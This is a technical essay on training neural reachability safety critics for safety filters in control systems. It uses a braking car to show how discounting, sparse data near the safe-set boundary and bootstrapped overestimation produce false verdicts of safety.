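# State coverage near the safe-set boundary when training reachability safety critics

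## What a safety critic learns and what its zero level set decides

A reachability safety critic is a neural network that estimates, for each state of a controlled system, whether the system can still avoid failure. It is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure indefinitely. Classical solvers compute this set on a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five variables. Reinforcement learning, which improves an estimate from recorded experience, doesn't need a grid. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*,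 used it to approximate safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. But the result then depends on which states the training data contain, and this coverage matters most along the surface where the critic's output changes sign.

### The safety value

Training a safety critic starts with a failure margin ℓ(s), a signed score of the current state s that the designer supplies and that turns negative once the system has failed. For a mobile robot, the margin might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a walking robot, it might be some combination of body height and tilt.

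The failure margin describes only the present, and a system can be past saving well before it fails. The safe set is the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever. A state outside it that has not failed yet is a doomed state: nothing has gone wrong so far, but no action can now prevent it. To tell doomed states from safe ones, reachability theory looks at the worst moment of the best possible future:

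V*(s) = max over courses of action of ( min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

This is the safety value, the lowest failure margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from s. A positive value means that the system can stay safe throughout, and the size of the number is the room to spare, in the units of ℓ. The zero level set of V*, the states where it equals zero, is the true boundary of the safe set. (Some authors flip the sign, so that positive means danger. Others add an adversarial disturbance and take the worst case over that too.)

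### A car heading for a wall

For most systems of interest, nobody can write down V*, but a braking car is an exception. Its state is its distance p to a wall, from 0 to 10 m, and its speed v towards the wall, from 0 to 6 m/s. The car can brake at any rate up to 2 m/s² and cannot reverse. The failure margin is ℓ = p. The wall does not stop the car, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and p becomes negative once the car passes through it.

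No course of action keeps the car farther from the wall than full braking from the first moment, so V* is simply the distance left when the car has stopped. At 2 m/s² the car stops after v/2 seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it covers v²/4 metres. Hence

V*(p, v) = p − v²/4

and the boundary is the curve p = v²/4, which runs from the wall itself at standstill out to 9 m at 6 m/s. Doomed states fill 30 per cent of the rectangle.

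A small increase in speed can make a safe state unsafe. At 5 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the car needs 4 m to stop, so V* = 1 and the state is safe with a metre to spare. At 5 m and 5 m/s, it needs 6.25 m, so V* = −1.25 and a collision is unavoidable, although the failure margin is still 5 m. Even under full braking, the car hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later at 2.2 m/s.

In this example, no action can raise V*, which will matter for the data. Under full braking, p and v²/4 both fall at v metres per second, so V* stays constant. If the car brakes at a lower rate b, V* falls at v(1 − b/2) metres per second. A safe car can therefore only keep or lose its margin, and a car with negative V* cannot become safe.

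### From the definition to a learning rule

The definition of V* refers to an infinite future, which no data set contains. Dynamic programming replaces it with a condition on neighbouring moments. The worst moment of the future is either now or later, so

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. This is the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, and computing its right-hand side is called a backup. On the car, take the safe state at 5 m and 4 m/s and a time step of half a second. Full braking leads to 3.25 m and 3 m/s, where V* is again 1. Coasting leads to 3 m and 4 m/s, where V* is −1. The maximum picks braking, and min{5, 1} gives 1, as it should. Half a second of coasting would have doomed the car.

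If we start from V = ℓ and repeat the backup over all states, the values converge slowly to V*. With steps of 0.1 s, the value of the doomed state at 5 m and 5 m/s does not turn negative until the fourteenth sweep, because the braking car first passes the wall at step 14.

A neural network, however, starts from random weights rather than from V = ℓ, and training it on the undiscounted equation may not lead it to the correct value function. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that any constant below the lowest possible failure margin also solves this equation. If a critic outputs −20 for every state of the car, the backup leaves it unchanged, so further training on that equation would not correct it.

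The cure is a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1. Akametalu and colleagues shifted the margins so that none was positive and multiplied the next state's value by γ. Fisac and colleagues proposed a different form, which many later papers adopt:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and the present margin is the final score. The purpose of introducing γ is to make the backup a contraction, which means that applying it to any two value functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. The equation therefore has only one solution, and repeated backups converge to it from any starting point. Convergence proofs for temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate a small step towards its backup with each sample, rely on this property.

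### Training the critic

In practice the critic usually scores a state together with an action, Q(s, a), so that one can compare actions without a model of the system. The system runs, in simulation or in reality, and each step yields a transition: the state, its failure margin, the action, and the next state. A replay buffer stores these transitions. Training draws random batches from the buffer and, for each transition, computes the target

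y = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

and then adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves closer to y. Where actions are continuous, a second network that proposes the safest action stands in for the maximum.

Only ℓ(s) in the target is a measurement. The other term is the critic's own estimate at the next state, s′. Building targets this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from fragments of experience that never reach a failure, which is a great practical advantage, but it also means that a target is only as good as the estimate at s′. For the doomed car at 5 m and 5 m/s, the first measured failure is fourteen transitions away, and information about it has to propagate back through every estimate in between.

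### Why the sign near zero matters most

A safety filter uses a safety critic to decide when to override a task controller. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes the common arrangement, in which the task controller acts while the critic's value is above a threshold and the safest known controller takes over otherwise. When the threshold is zero, control switches at the critic's zero level set.

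Most of what the critic has learned therefore never affects behaviour. At 10 m and 1 m/s the true value is 9.75, and a critic that outputs 7 or 12 there produces the same decision. Near the boundary, an error of half a metre can cause a collision. Suppose the task controller commands the car to coast from 5 m at 4 m/s, and the filter checks the next state every tenth of a second. Each step of coasting lowers the safety value by 0.4 m. With exact values, the filter permits two steps and refuses the third, and the car stops 0.2 m short of the wall. If the critic scores everything 0.5 m too high, the filter permits the third step as well. It then brakes fully from a state whose true value is −0.2, and the car reaches the wall at 0.9 m/s.

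That third step ended in a false safe, which is a doomed or failed state that the critic scores as positive. The opposite error, a false unsafe, is a safe state with a negative score. The two errors have different consequences because doom is irreversible. After a false unsafe, the car brakes earlier than it had to and loses some time, or in a bad case the filter blocks a task that the car could have done safely. After a false safe, the filter doesn't intervene during the last moments in which an override could have helped, and a correct score one step later comes too late. A user can guard against false safes by raising the threshold above zero, but only if the critic's error near the boundary stays smaller than the increase.

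It also helps to place the boundary accurately, not just conservatively, because a controller that drives a system hard will spend much of its time near it. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that switching filters intervene only near the boundary and cause jerky control when the task controller keeps pushing outwards.

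### Errors that come from the discount

Discounting can misplace the boundary even when the data are not at fault. The discounted equation has a single solution, but it is not V*. Each backup mixes in a share of the present margin ℓ(s), which is never lower than V*(s) and is much higher in states where failure is unavoidable. The discounted value is therefore too high, and the apparent safe set is too large. Akametalu and colleagues proved the same inequality for their own form of discounting.

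For the car one can calculate the size of the effect. Under full braking the margin only falls, so the discounted value is a weighted average of the margins on the way to the stop, with the early, comfortable ones included. At ten steps a second, this gives:

| Discount factor γ | Value at 5 m and 5 m/s | Apparent boundary at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.09 | 2.91 m |
| 0.99 | −0.73 | 5.73 m |
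| 0.999 | −1.20 | 6.20 m |
| none (exact) | −1.25 | 6.25 m |

At γ = 0.9, the doomed state becomes a false safe even with perfect data and a perfect network. At γ = 0.99, its value has the correct sign, but every state at that speed between 5.73 m and 6.25 m is still a false safe. The effect is largest when the worst moment is far in the future. At 1 m/s, where that moment comes sooner, a discount of 0.99 shifts the boundary by only half a centimetre. In practice, discount bias can be recognised because it shrinks as γ rises but does not change with more samples.

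The usual remedy is to start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training, but a higher γ means that a larger error can remain when the values have almost stopped changing. Under a standard bound on contractions, which Akametalu and colleagues quote, the remaining error is at most the largest change that one backup makes to any value, divided by 1 − γ. If that change is one centimetre, the error can be as large as a metre with γ at 0.99, and ten metres with γ at 0.999. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes stability and accuracy as coupled because γ governs both.

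Their experiments on a simulated humanoid robot show that a critic can perform badly even with adequate data. They evaluated a fixed walking policy rather than the best possible actions, and raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The one-step discounted critic classified 49 to 60 per cent of the states that led to a failure as safe, depending on the task. A network fitted directly to the recorded rollout outcomes made that mistake for fewer than 3 per cent of them, so the data contained information that the critic did not learn from one-step targets. Some of the critic's error comes from discount bias and some from the slow spread of information along a chain of bootstrapped estimates, which multi-step targets shorten. The comparison does not separate the two.

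Several operators from 2026 aim to keep the zero level set exact under discounting, including those in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) and *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). El-Hajj and colleagues multiply future margins by a positive factor that decays with time, which changes their size but not their sign. Even when the zero level set is exact in theory, it can be hard to compute accurately. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) uses a similar discounted value for problems that also have a goal to reach, and finds that heavy discounting brings values so close to zero that a solver can stop early with boundary points misclassified.

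Removing discount bias also leaves the network's own errors. Hsu and colleagues studied problems with both a goal and a failure set, for which they proved that discounting errs only on the cautious side. Yet their trained critics predicted success where the learned policy failed, at rates of 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two versions of a simple car, 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a pursuit game between two cars. The opposite error was rarer in every case. A poor policy accounts for some of these false successes, since the test ran the learned policy and not the best one. But Hsu and colleagues attributed one false success in the pursuit game to an inaccurate network value at a joint state seldom visited in training, which the cars reached after an odd manoeuvre by the defender. Their convergence proof covers tables of values, not networks, and assumes unlimited exploration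 in which every state and every action keeps recurring.

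## Why exploratory data rarely reach the boundary

The transitions in a replay buffer usually come from a policy with random noise added to its actions. The convergence proof assumes unlimited exploration, but this method provides far less. The resulting data rarely reach the boundary of the safe set, for several reasons that require different remedies.

### A thin target

The boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space. The car's state space is a rectangle and its boundary is a curve, so a randomly drawn state almost never lies exactly on it. In practice the critic has to learn from the boundary band, the states whose safety value lies within a small distance of zero. If that distance is 0.1 m, the band at speed v covers the positions from v²/4 − 0.1 to v²/4 + 0.1. It is 0.2 m wide, and over speeds from 0 to 6 m/s its area is

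0.2 × 6 = 1.2

Below 0.63 m/s, part of the band lies behind the wall, outside the rectangle. Excluding that part reduces the band's area by 0.04, to 1.16. The rectangle's area is 10 × 6 = 60, so about 2 per cent (1.16/60) of uniformly drawn states fall in the band. A training batch of 256 such states contains about five from the band.

This share need not shrink sharply in higher dimensions. For a thin band, it is roughly proportional to the band's width, however many state variables there are. Adding a variable that does not affect safety, such as the car's sideways position in front of a long wall, leaves the share unchanged. With two independent cars, each heading for its own wall, the joint safety value is the lower of the two cars' values, and the share rises to 2.7 per cent because either car can bring the joint state near the boundary. With ten cars the share is 0.8 per cent, but only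 2.8 per cent of states are safe.

The extent of the boundary, however, does grow with dimension. If we divide each state variable into ten intervals, the car's boundary passes through about 20 of the 100 cells, while the boundary of a system with six state variables passes through something like 100,000 of a million. If 2 per cent of a million uniform draws land in the band, the car has about a thousand samples per boundary cell, while the larger system has only one for every five cells.

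Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, proved a related result for forward reachable sets, which contain the states that a system can arrive at from a given set of starting states. In the worst case, any method that estimates such a set from independent random samples needs a number of samples that grows like (1/r)ⁿ to get within a distance r of the true set, where n is the number of state variables. Halving r therefore multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ. The number also grows exponentially with the time horizon, because the dynamics can pull neighbouring trajectories apart. An estimate can miss very little probability and still have badly the wrong shape, if the part it misses is thin or far from the rest. The bound doesn't carry over directly to safety critics, because a critic fits a function instead of outlining a cloud of points, and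 a network may interpolate well across the gaps where the boundary is smooth, but it is still difficult to cover a large surface with scattered samples.

Uniform sampling can also fail outright. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) describes a network trained on the governing equation of a quadrotor with ten state variables. The relative error on the tested slices was 1.15 per cent when training points were concentrated near the region where the value changes from low to high, and 99.6 per cent when the same network was trained on uniform points with the same nominal budget. This result comes from a single run and did not involve reinforcement learning.

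### Ordinary behaviour keeps its distance

Exploratory data are not uniform, and a sensible policy avoids the boundary. Consider a driver who always brakes at 1 m/s², half of what the car can do, and times the braking to stop exactly at the wall. The stopping distance is v²/2, so the car follows the curve p = v²/2, and its safety value on the way is

V* = v²/2 − v²/4 = v²/4

This is 0.1 m or less only when v is below about 0.63 m/s, so the driver enters the band in the last 20 cm.

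The share of samples in the band can therefore be misleading. An approach along this curve from 10 m takes about 4.5 seconds. At ten recordings a second, six of the 45 recorded states lie in the band. That is 13 per cent, a far higher share than uniform sampling gives, but all six lie at the low-speed end of the boundary, where the answer is obvious. None lie between 0.63 and 6 m/s, where a filter might have to prevent a crash. If the driver prefers to stop a metre short of the wall, no recorded states lie in the band.

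Normal driving also rarely reaches the boundary. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* that a car in normal driving is usually well within its stability limits, and that emergency manoeuvres bring it close to the limits of its tyres. They trained their critic on recordings of extreme driving with a real vehicle.

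More data of the same kind do not help much. For the humanoid experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps in each environment, which gave about two million transitions, all from the policy under evaluation. Their network initially scored every state as safe, so only these rollouts could correct this.

### Crossings leave few samples

A reckless driver does cross the boundary, but quickly. Coasting at 4 m/s lowers V* by 0.4 m in a tenth of a second, so the car passes through the 0.2 m band in a twentieth of a second. With recordings a tenth of a second apart, half of all crossings leave no sample in the band. Collecting a thousand band states at this speed would take about two thousand crossings, each of which makes a crash unavoidable. That is feasible in a simulator but not with a real vehicle. Recording more often gives more samples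 per crossing, but they are nearly identical.

A car stays in the band for long only if its emergency braking is almost perfect. If it enters at 4 m/s and brakes fully, its safety value stays constant until it stops two seconds later, which yields 20 recordings along the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) identifies such barely safe trajectories as especially informative for training. They are also the trajectories that an untrained policy is least likely to produce, because it would have to get into serious danger and then react almost perfectly.

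### Failed episodes are short

Most training set-ups end an episode at failure. A car that coasts from 10 m at 4 m/s reaches the wall after 2.5 seconds and produces 25 transitions, of which the last ten start from doomed states. If half of all episodes crash like this and the other half stay safe until a 500-step limit, doomed states make up only 10 of every 525 transitions, or 1.9 per cent of the buffer.

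Letting episodes continue after a failure would add little, because the extra transitions would start from failed states, where the failure margin is already negative. The buffer has too few transitions between the last safe state and the failure, and it can gain more only when a trajectory approaches failure again.

### How a filter changes its own training data

Visits to the boundary become rarer as training succeeds. Once the learned safety policy brakes fully, each episode keeps the safety value it started with. A car that starts at 10 m and 4 m/s stops with 6 m to spare, and every state in that episode has V* = 6. An earlier, less effective version of the policy would have lost some of that margin and visited states with lower values. But a fixed-size replay buffer discards its oldest entries first. If it holds a million transitions, a crash recorded at step 200,000 is gone by step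 1.2 million, and a competent policy may not have produced another.

A safety filter that is active during data collection limits coverage more abruptly. In the earlier coasting example, the filter with exact values takes over at V* = 0.2 m, and the car stays at that value for the 20 steps until it stops. From other starting points, the car would settle somewhere between 0 and 0.4 m. The data therefore include many samples just inside the surface where the filter switches, and none beyond it. If we raise the threshold to 0.5 m, the car settles at 0.5 m or more, and the band stays empty on both sides of the boundary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a simulated flight of this kind. The task controller flew a quadrotor straight at its goal, ignoring obstacles, the filter intervened as the learned value approached zero, and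 the recorded value stayed positive throughout. Training on such flights would give the critic no examples from beyond the boundary.

Data collected under the safety filter correct only some of the critic's errors. Where the critic is too optimistic, the task controller can carry the system across the true boundary. The resulting failure enters the buffer and can correct the critic for as long as it stays there. Where the critic is too cautious, the filter intervenes early, and the system never visits the states that would show the caution to be unnecessary.

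In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy and its critics in simulation, with episodes that could start anywhere. They then froze both and used them as a filter while a second policy learned to reach goals. With the filter in place, the worst run on a cart balancing a pole had 27 failures in 500,000 steps, and the worst on a drone had 7 in a million. At the cart's rate, about one in 70 random batches of 256 transitions would contain a failure. The buffer kept every transition, so the scarcity was not caused by discarding data. The filter also narrowed the range of states that the cart visited. The goal-reaching policy succeeded for about 70 per cent of the goals, against 98 per cent for an unfiltered learner, partly because some goals lay close to the ends of the track. In a typical failure, the critics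 disagreed strongly just beforehand, which Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues read as a sign that the safety policy had trained little on those states and actions.

Collecting data under a filter is sometimes justified. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that learning to be safe requires visits to unsafe states, yet they train their critic on a small buffer of recent rollouts gathered under its own filter. The critic estimates the probability that the current policy will fail, and data from an early, unsafe policy would make even cautious actions look dangerous because unsafe ones followed them. To keep some data near the boundary, they choose actions during pre-training whose estimated risk is just below the threshold. In later tasks, the filtered policy failed about 1 per cent of the time in a navigation problem and about 5 per cent for a walking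 robot, a third of the robot's rate without the critic. There is less reason to discard old failures when a critic uses the maximum over next actions, because its target does not depend on what the old policy did next.

Rabiee and Safari (2023) went furthest in avoiding failures. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a controller for an inverted pendulum without any safety violations by confining exploration to a set of states they could verify as safe and enlarging this set as a learned backup policy improved. The task policy determined which part of the set the pendulum visited, and so where data accumulated. But they also simulated where every backup policy would lead from each visited state, and added these trajectories to the buffer. With a good model of the dynamics, the buffer can therefore contain states that the real system never enters.

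All these figures count failures, not visits near the boundary. Papers on safety critics routinely report failures, success rates or the size of the learned safe set, but few seem to report what share of the training transitions had a safety value near zero. Failure counts are a poor substitute for that share because a system can stay near the boundary for hours without failing, or fail repeatedly with no recorded state near the boundary because it crosses that region between two recordings.

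### When safe states are the scarce ones

For the car, 70 per cent of uniformly drawn states are safe, but in other tasks hardly any are. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) studies two cars that have to pass each other where a stranded vehicle blocks part of the road. The paper's best policy brought both cars safely to their goals from only 5.3 per cent of uniformly drawn states. In many of the other states a car was heading for an obstacle at high speed, and in some a car merely faced the wrong way and could not reach its goal in time. The success rate on the paper's quadrotor benchmark was 4.8 per cent, because from most random starting states gravity makes it impossible for the quadrotor to stay within a limit on vertical speed.

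In tasks like these, a critic that labels every state doomed is right about 95 per cent of the time, because the data contain few safe states. The imbalance depends as much on where we draw the states as on the system. When Feng and colleagues started the two cars at opposite ends of the road, facing their goals at low speed as in normal traffic, all the starting states were safe by construction, and the policy failed in only 286 of 100,000 runs. Uniform sampling of the same task yields few safe states, realistic starts yield few doomed ones, and neither puts many samples near the boundary between them. Feng and colleagues trained on samples from the entire state space, which they acknowledge scales poorly to harder tasks.

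### Covering states is not covering actions

For a critic of the form Q(s, a), the data can cover states near the boundary but lack the actions that keep the system safe there. For example, a car at 5 m/s with a safety value of 0.05 m stays safe through the next tenth of a second only if it brakes at 1.8 m/s² or more. A braking rate chosen at random between 0 and 2 m/s² meets that requirement one time in ten. The training target at the preceding state uses the maximum score over actions, so it depends on the scores of exactly these rarely sampled actions.

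The filter uses the critic to score whatever action the task controller proposes, so the training data must cover actions as well as states. A buffer full of emergency stops covers the band's states well but records only hard braking there, so the critic's score for coasting is a guess. Recordings of reckless driving have the opposite gap, since they include coasting in the band but not the braking that would have saved the car. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, describe the first gap in critics trained only on their own safety policy's actions. The safety analysis by Srinivasan and colleagues excludes both gaps by assuming that the pre-training data cover the states and actions the system will meet later.

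## How missing data become false verdicts of safety

A gap in coverage does harm when the critic gets the sign of a state's value wrong there. Whether the sign is wrong depends on the size of the critic's error and how close the true value is to zero.

### Why the same error matters more near zero

Suppose the critic is wrong by at most ε at every state. It can then misjudge only states whose safety value lies between −ε and ε, because elsewhere an error of that size cannot change the sign. In the state space, the layer of doomed states that it may call safe has a thickness of roughly

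ε / (slope of V* across the boundary)

so a steep value function tolerates larger errors. On the car, V* rises by one metre for every metre of distance, and a critic that scores everything 0.5 m too high puts the boundary 0.5 m too close to the wall. Measured in speed, the slope is v/2. The same error misplaces the boundary by 0.2 m/s at 5 m/s, but by 0.45 m/s at 2 m/s. Over the whole rectangle, it turns 14 per cent of the doomed states into false safes. Heavy discounting, which brings values close to zero, leaves less room for such errors, as Wang and Zhang note in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

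The physical consequences also start at zero. Full braking reduces v² by 4 for every metre travelled, so a doomed car reaches the wall with v² − 4p = −4V*, at a speed of

2√(−V*)

A state with V* = −0.5 m that the critic classifies as safe therefore ends in a collision at about 1.4 m/s, even if the car brakes fully from that moment. Impact speed scales with the square root of the error, so reducing the error from 0.5 m to 0.1 m only lowers the impact speed to 0.6 m/s. The real impact may be harder, because the filter brakes even later.

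### A threshold protects only where the error has a bound

The obvious defence is to raise the filter's threshold by the size of the error. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, proved when this works. Their method trains a policy that pursues its task where the critic's score indicates safety and heads for safer states elsewhere. Suppose the critic's error is at most ε for every state and action on which this switch consults it. Then

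Q(s, a) ≥ ε implies Q*(s, a) ≥ 0

where Q* is the exact score, since it can be at most ε lower than the critic's. The same holds for a state's value, which they estimate as the highest score among a handful of candidate actions. If one candidate scores at least ε, that action really is safe, and so is the state. With the threshold at zero, any state or action that the switch wrongly accepts has a true value between −ε and zero.

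Li and colleagues left the threshold at zero in their experiments and acknowledge that the result assumes the error bound rather than proving it. A coverage gap breaks this assumption. Suppose a critic for the car is accurate to 0.1 m wherever it has data, but outputs +0.5 m for the unvisited state at 5 m and 5 m/s. The true value is −1.25 m, so the error there is 1.75 m. A threshold of 0.1 m looks sufficient on the recorded data, but with it the filter would not intervene in this state. With a threshold of 1.75 m, the filter would stop the car, but it would also override every car with less than 1.75 m to spare, including those in well-covered regions.

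Correcting each region of the state space separately shrinks the safe set less than a uniform correction does. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes a method that verifies a learned value function and corrects it by an error bound. In one example, correcting each region by its own error gave a safe set 35 per cent larger than a uniform correction did. But to choose the regions, the method used a network trained on a million random starting states and the outcomes of running the system from each, so it still needed data from the places where the critic might be wrong.

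### How a guess spreads to recorded states

A network outputs a value for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Where data are missing, that value depends on how the network fitted the data elsewhere. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting error extrapolation error and note that it can be arbitrarily large when there are no similar data. In a buffer filled mostly with safe driving, most of the fitted values are positive, so the network could plausibly output a positive value where data are missing too.

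Bootstrapping then spreads the guess to states that are in the data. Suppose a recording shows the car coasting at 5 m/s from 6 m to 5.5 m and then to 5 m, where the recording ends. All three states are doomed, with true values of −0.25, −0.75 and −1.25. If the critic assigns +0.5 to the last state, the undiscounted target for coasting at 5.5 m is min{5.5, 0.5} = 0.5. Once the critic has learned this value, the target for coasting at 6 m is also 0.5. The critic therefore learns to rate both states as safe, even though both are in the buffer.

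To see how much this copying matters in their humanoid experiments, Chen and colleagues also varied how many steps of recorded margins each target included before using the critic's own estimate. With a single step, the critic classified 47 to 60 per cent of the states leading to failure as safe, depending on the task. The share was 32 to 48 per cent with an average of two steps, and 0.4 to 9 per cent with an average of 20. The recordings were of the same kind throughout, and the policy was fixed, so choosing among actions did not cause these errors. Longer targets can help only if the recording continues until the failure. In the coasting example, they would still end in the guess at 5 m.

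Because the safety target takes the minimum of ℓ(s) and the next value, it can never exceed the present failure margin. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards and has no such cap. When Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on a million transitions from an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. The cap stops a safety critic's targets from diverging like this, but it is too loose to keep their sign correct. On the true boundary at 5 m/s, the failure margin is 6.25 m, so the cap allows a target to be more than six metres too high.

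### Why the maximum favours overestimates

So far the guess has simply happened to be too high. The maximum over actions makes this likely even when the critic's errors are as often too low as too high. Consider a car at 3.75 m and 4 m/s, which is doomed with V* = −0.25, and let it choose among five braking rates for the next tenth of a second:

| Braking rate | True score | Score with an error of +0.5 |
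|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1.5 m/s² | −0.35 | +0.15 |
| 1 m/s² | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 m/s² | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0 | −0.65 | −0.15 |

Suppose the critic errs on each action independently, by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so that its average error is zero. The state then looks safe if any of the three hardest braking rates receives a positive error, which happens in seven cases out of eight (88 per cent). With the car back at 4.25 m, where V* = +0.25, the state looks unsafe only if all five errors are negative, which happens in one case out of 32 (3 per cent). Unbiased errors therefore produce a false safe much more often than a false unsafe in this example.

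Real errors are not independent, and they are larger for actions missing from the buffer, so the maximum tends to select untried actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as a persistent overestimation bias, although extrapolation error alone can be positive or negative. Jiang and colleagues report the same optimistic bias in a reachability critic trained on driving data. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a safety filter from fixed data, attributes the bias to the lack of recorded transitions showing where untried actions lead. Both of these safety methods avoid the plain maximum, but others still use it, including *CrossSafe* (2026), which trains its critic on transitions from rollouts.

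A learner that still collects data can correct its estimate of the overrated action by trying it, which usually causes a failure. This correction isn't possible when training on a fixed data set.

### A wrong critic that fits every transition

One might hope that false safes at least reveal themselves during training through a large residual, the difference between the target and the critic's output. They need not. Suppose every recorded position of the car is at least 0.5 m from the wall, and take a critic that outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. On each recorded transition, the undiscounted target is

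min{p, 0.5} = 0.5

so the residual is zero everywhere in the data. This critic calls every doomed state safe, including any that the buffer contains, and further training would leave it as it is.

Discounting does not help. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01p + 0.99 × 0.5, and the residual is

0.01(ℓ − 0.5)

This is zero at 0.5 m and reaches its maximum, a small 0.095, at 10 m. Because it is never negative, training pushes the values up, away from the correct verdict for the doomed states. More generally, if no recorded margin is below 0.5 m and the critic's estimates at the next states are all at least 0.5, then no target can be below 0.5. A negative target would require an estimate that was already negative, no matter how many more transitions of the same kind were collected.

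*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of such recordings, in which somebody stops a robot whenever it comes close to a collision. The last recorded state contains no violation, though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. If the training code treats the stop as a natural end and uses the last margin as the final score, the training target itself is wrong, so the false verdict of safety no longer depends on a guess.

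Xue and colleagues fill the gap with knowledge from outside the recordings. A language model turns a verbal description of the constraint into a function that marks unsafe states. A learned dynamics model then simulates onwards from recorded states, and training uses the simulated trajectories that contain a violation. In simulated benchmark tasks with few or no recorded violations, this reduced violations for several learning algorithms. The method works only as far as the dynamics model is reliable beyond its own data, so they mark a wider region as unsafe to shorten the simulated path to a violation.

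The constant critic is an instance of a general result. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, proved for ordinary sums of rewards that if the data lack even one relevant transition, some wrong value function satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on the rest. Their simplest example has two states and no rewards, so all true values are zero. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, assigning C to the first and C/γ to the second gives zero residual for any C. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, minimising residuals directly produced the smallest residuals but less accurate values than fitting the network to fixed targets.

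They also found that residuals can be small where the critic is wrong, even when no data are missing, because errors of the same sign at the two ends of a transition largely cancel. On the car, a critic that outputs V* + 0.5 has zero undiscounted residual at any speed above 1.4 m/s. Full braking keeps V* constant, so the critic is wrong by the same amount at the state and its best successor. At lower speeds, the failure margin drops below the inflated value and the residual becomes nonzero. Prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large residuals, would pass over the fast states where the correct sign matters most to a filter.

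### What complete data would rule out

Even when no data are missing, the undiscounted equation has wrong solutions, such as the constant critic of −20, but they are all too cautious. If V is a solution over all states and we always choose the action with the highest next value, the equation makes V(s) at most ℓ(s) and at most the value at the next state. Applying this at each step shows that V(s) is no higher than any failure margin along the resulting chain of states, and therefore no higher than V*(s). Optimistic solutions such as the constant 0.5 are possible only when the chain leaves the data before it reaches its lowest failure margin.

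This protection applies only when the task is to avoid failure. When the task is to reach a goal, *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) shows that the undiscounted equation also has solutions that are too optimistic. In its example, one action keeps the system in place and another reaches the goal half the time. Any value of at least one half for staying in place satisfies the equation, even though staying in place never reaches the goal.

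Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, worked out what the wrong solutions look like for a critic that gives only a yes-or-no verdict. With 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe (they use the reverse), their equation becomes

c(s, a) = g(s) · max over a′ of c(s′, a′)

where g(s) is 1 until the system has failed and 0 afterwards. An action is safe if the present state has not failed and some safe action is available at the next one. Without a discount, the equation has several solutions. Castellano and colleagues proved that one solution, which they call spurious, labels everything unsafe. In every other solution, the states with at least one safe action form a set in which the system can remain for ever without failing, and which it cannot enter from outside.

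In the car example, one such solution labels a state safe exactly when V* is at least 3 m. Full braking preserves the 3 m, and a car with less can never get back to 3 m, so the labels are consistent at every transition, but they are too cautious. Any other distance works as well, so there are infinitely many such solutions, and none of them labels a doomed state safe.

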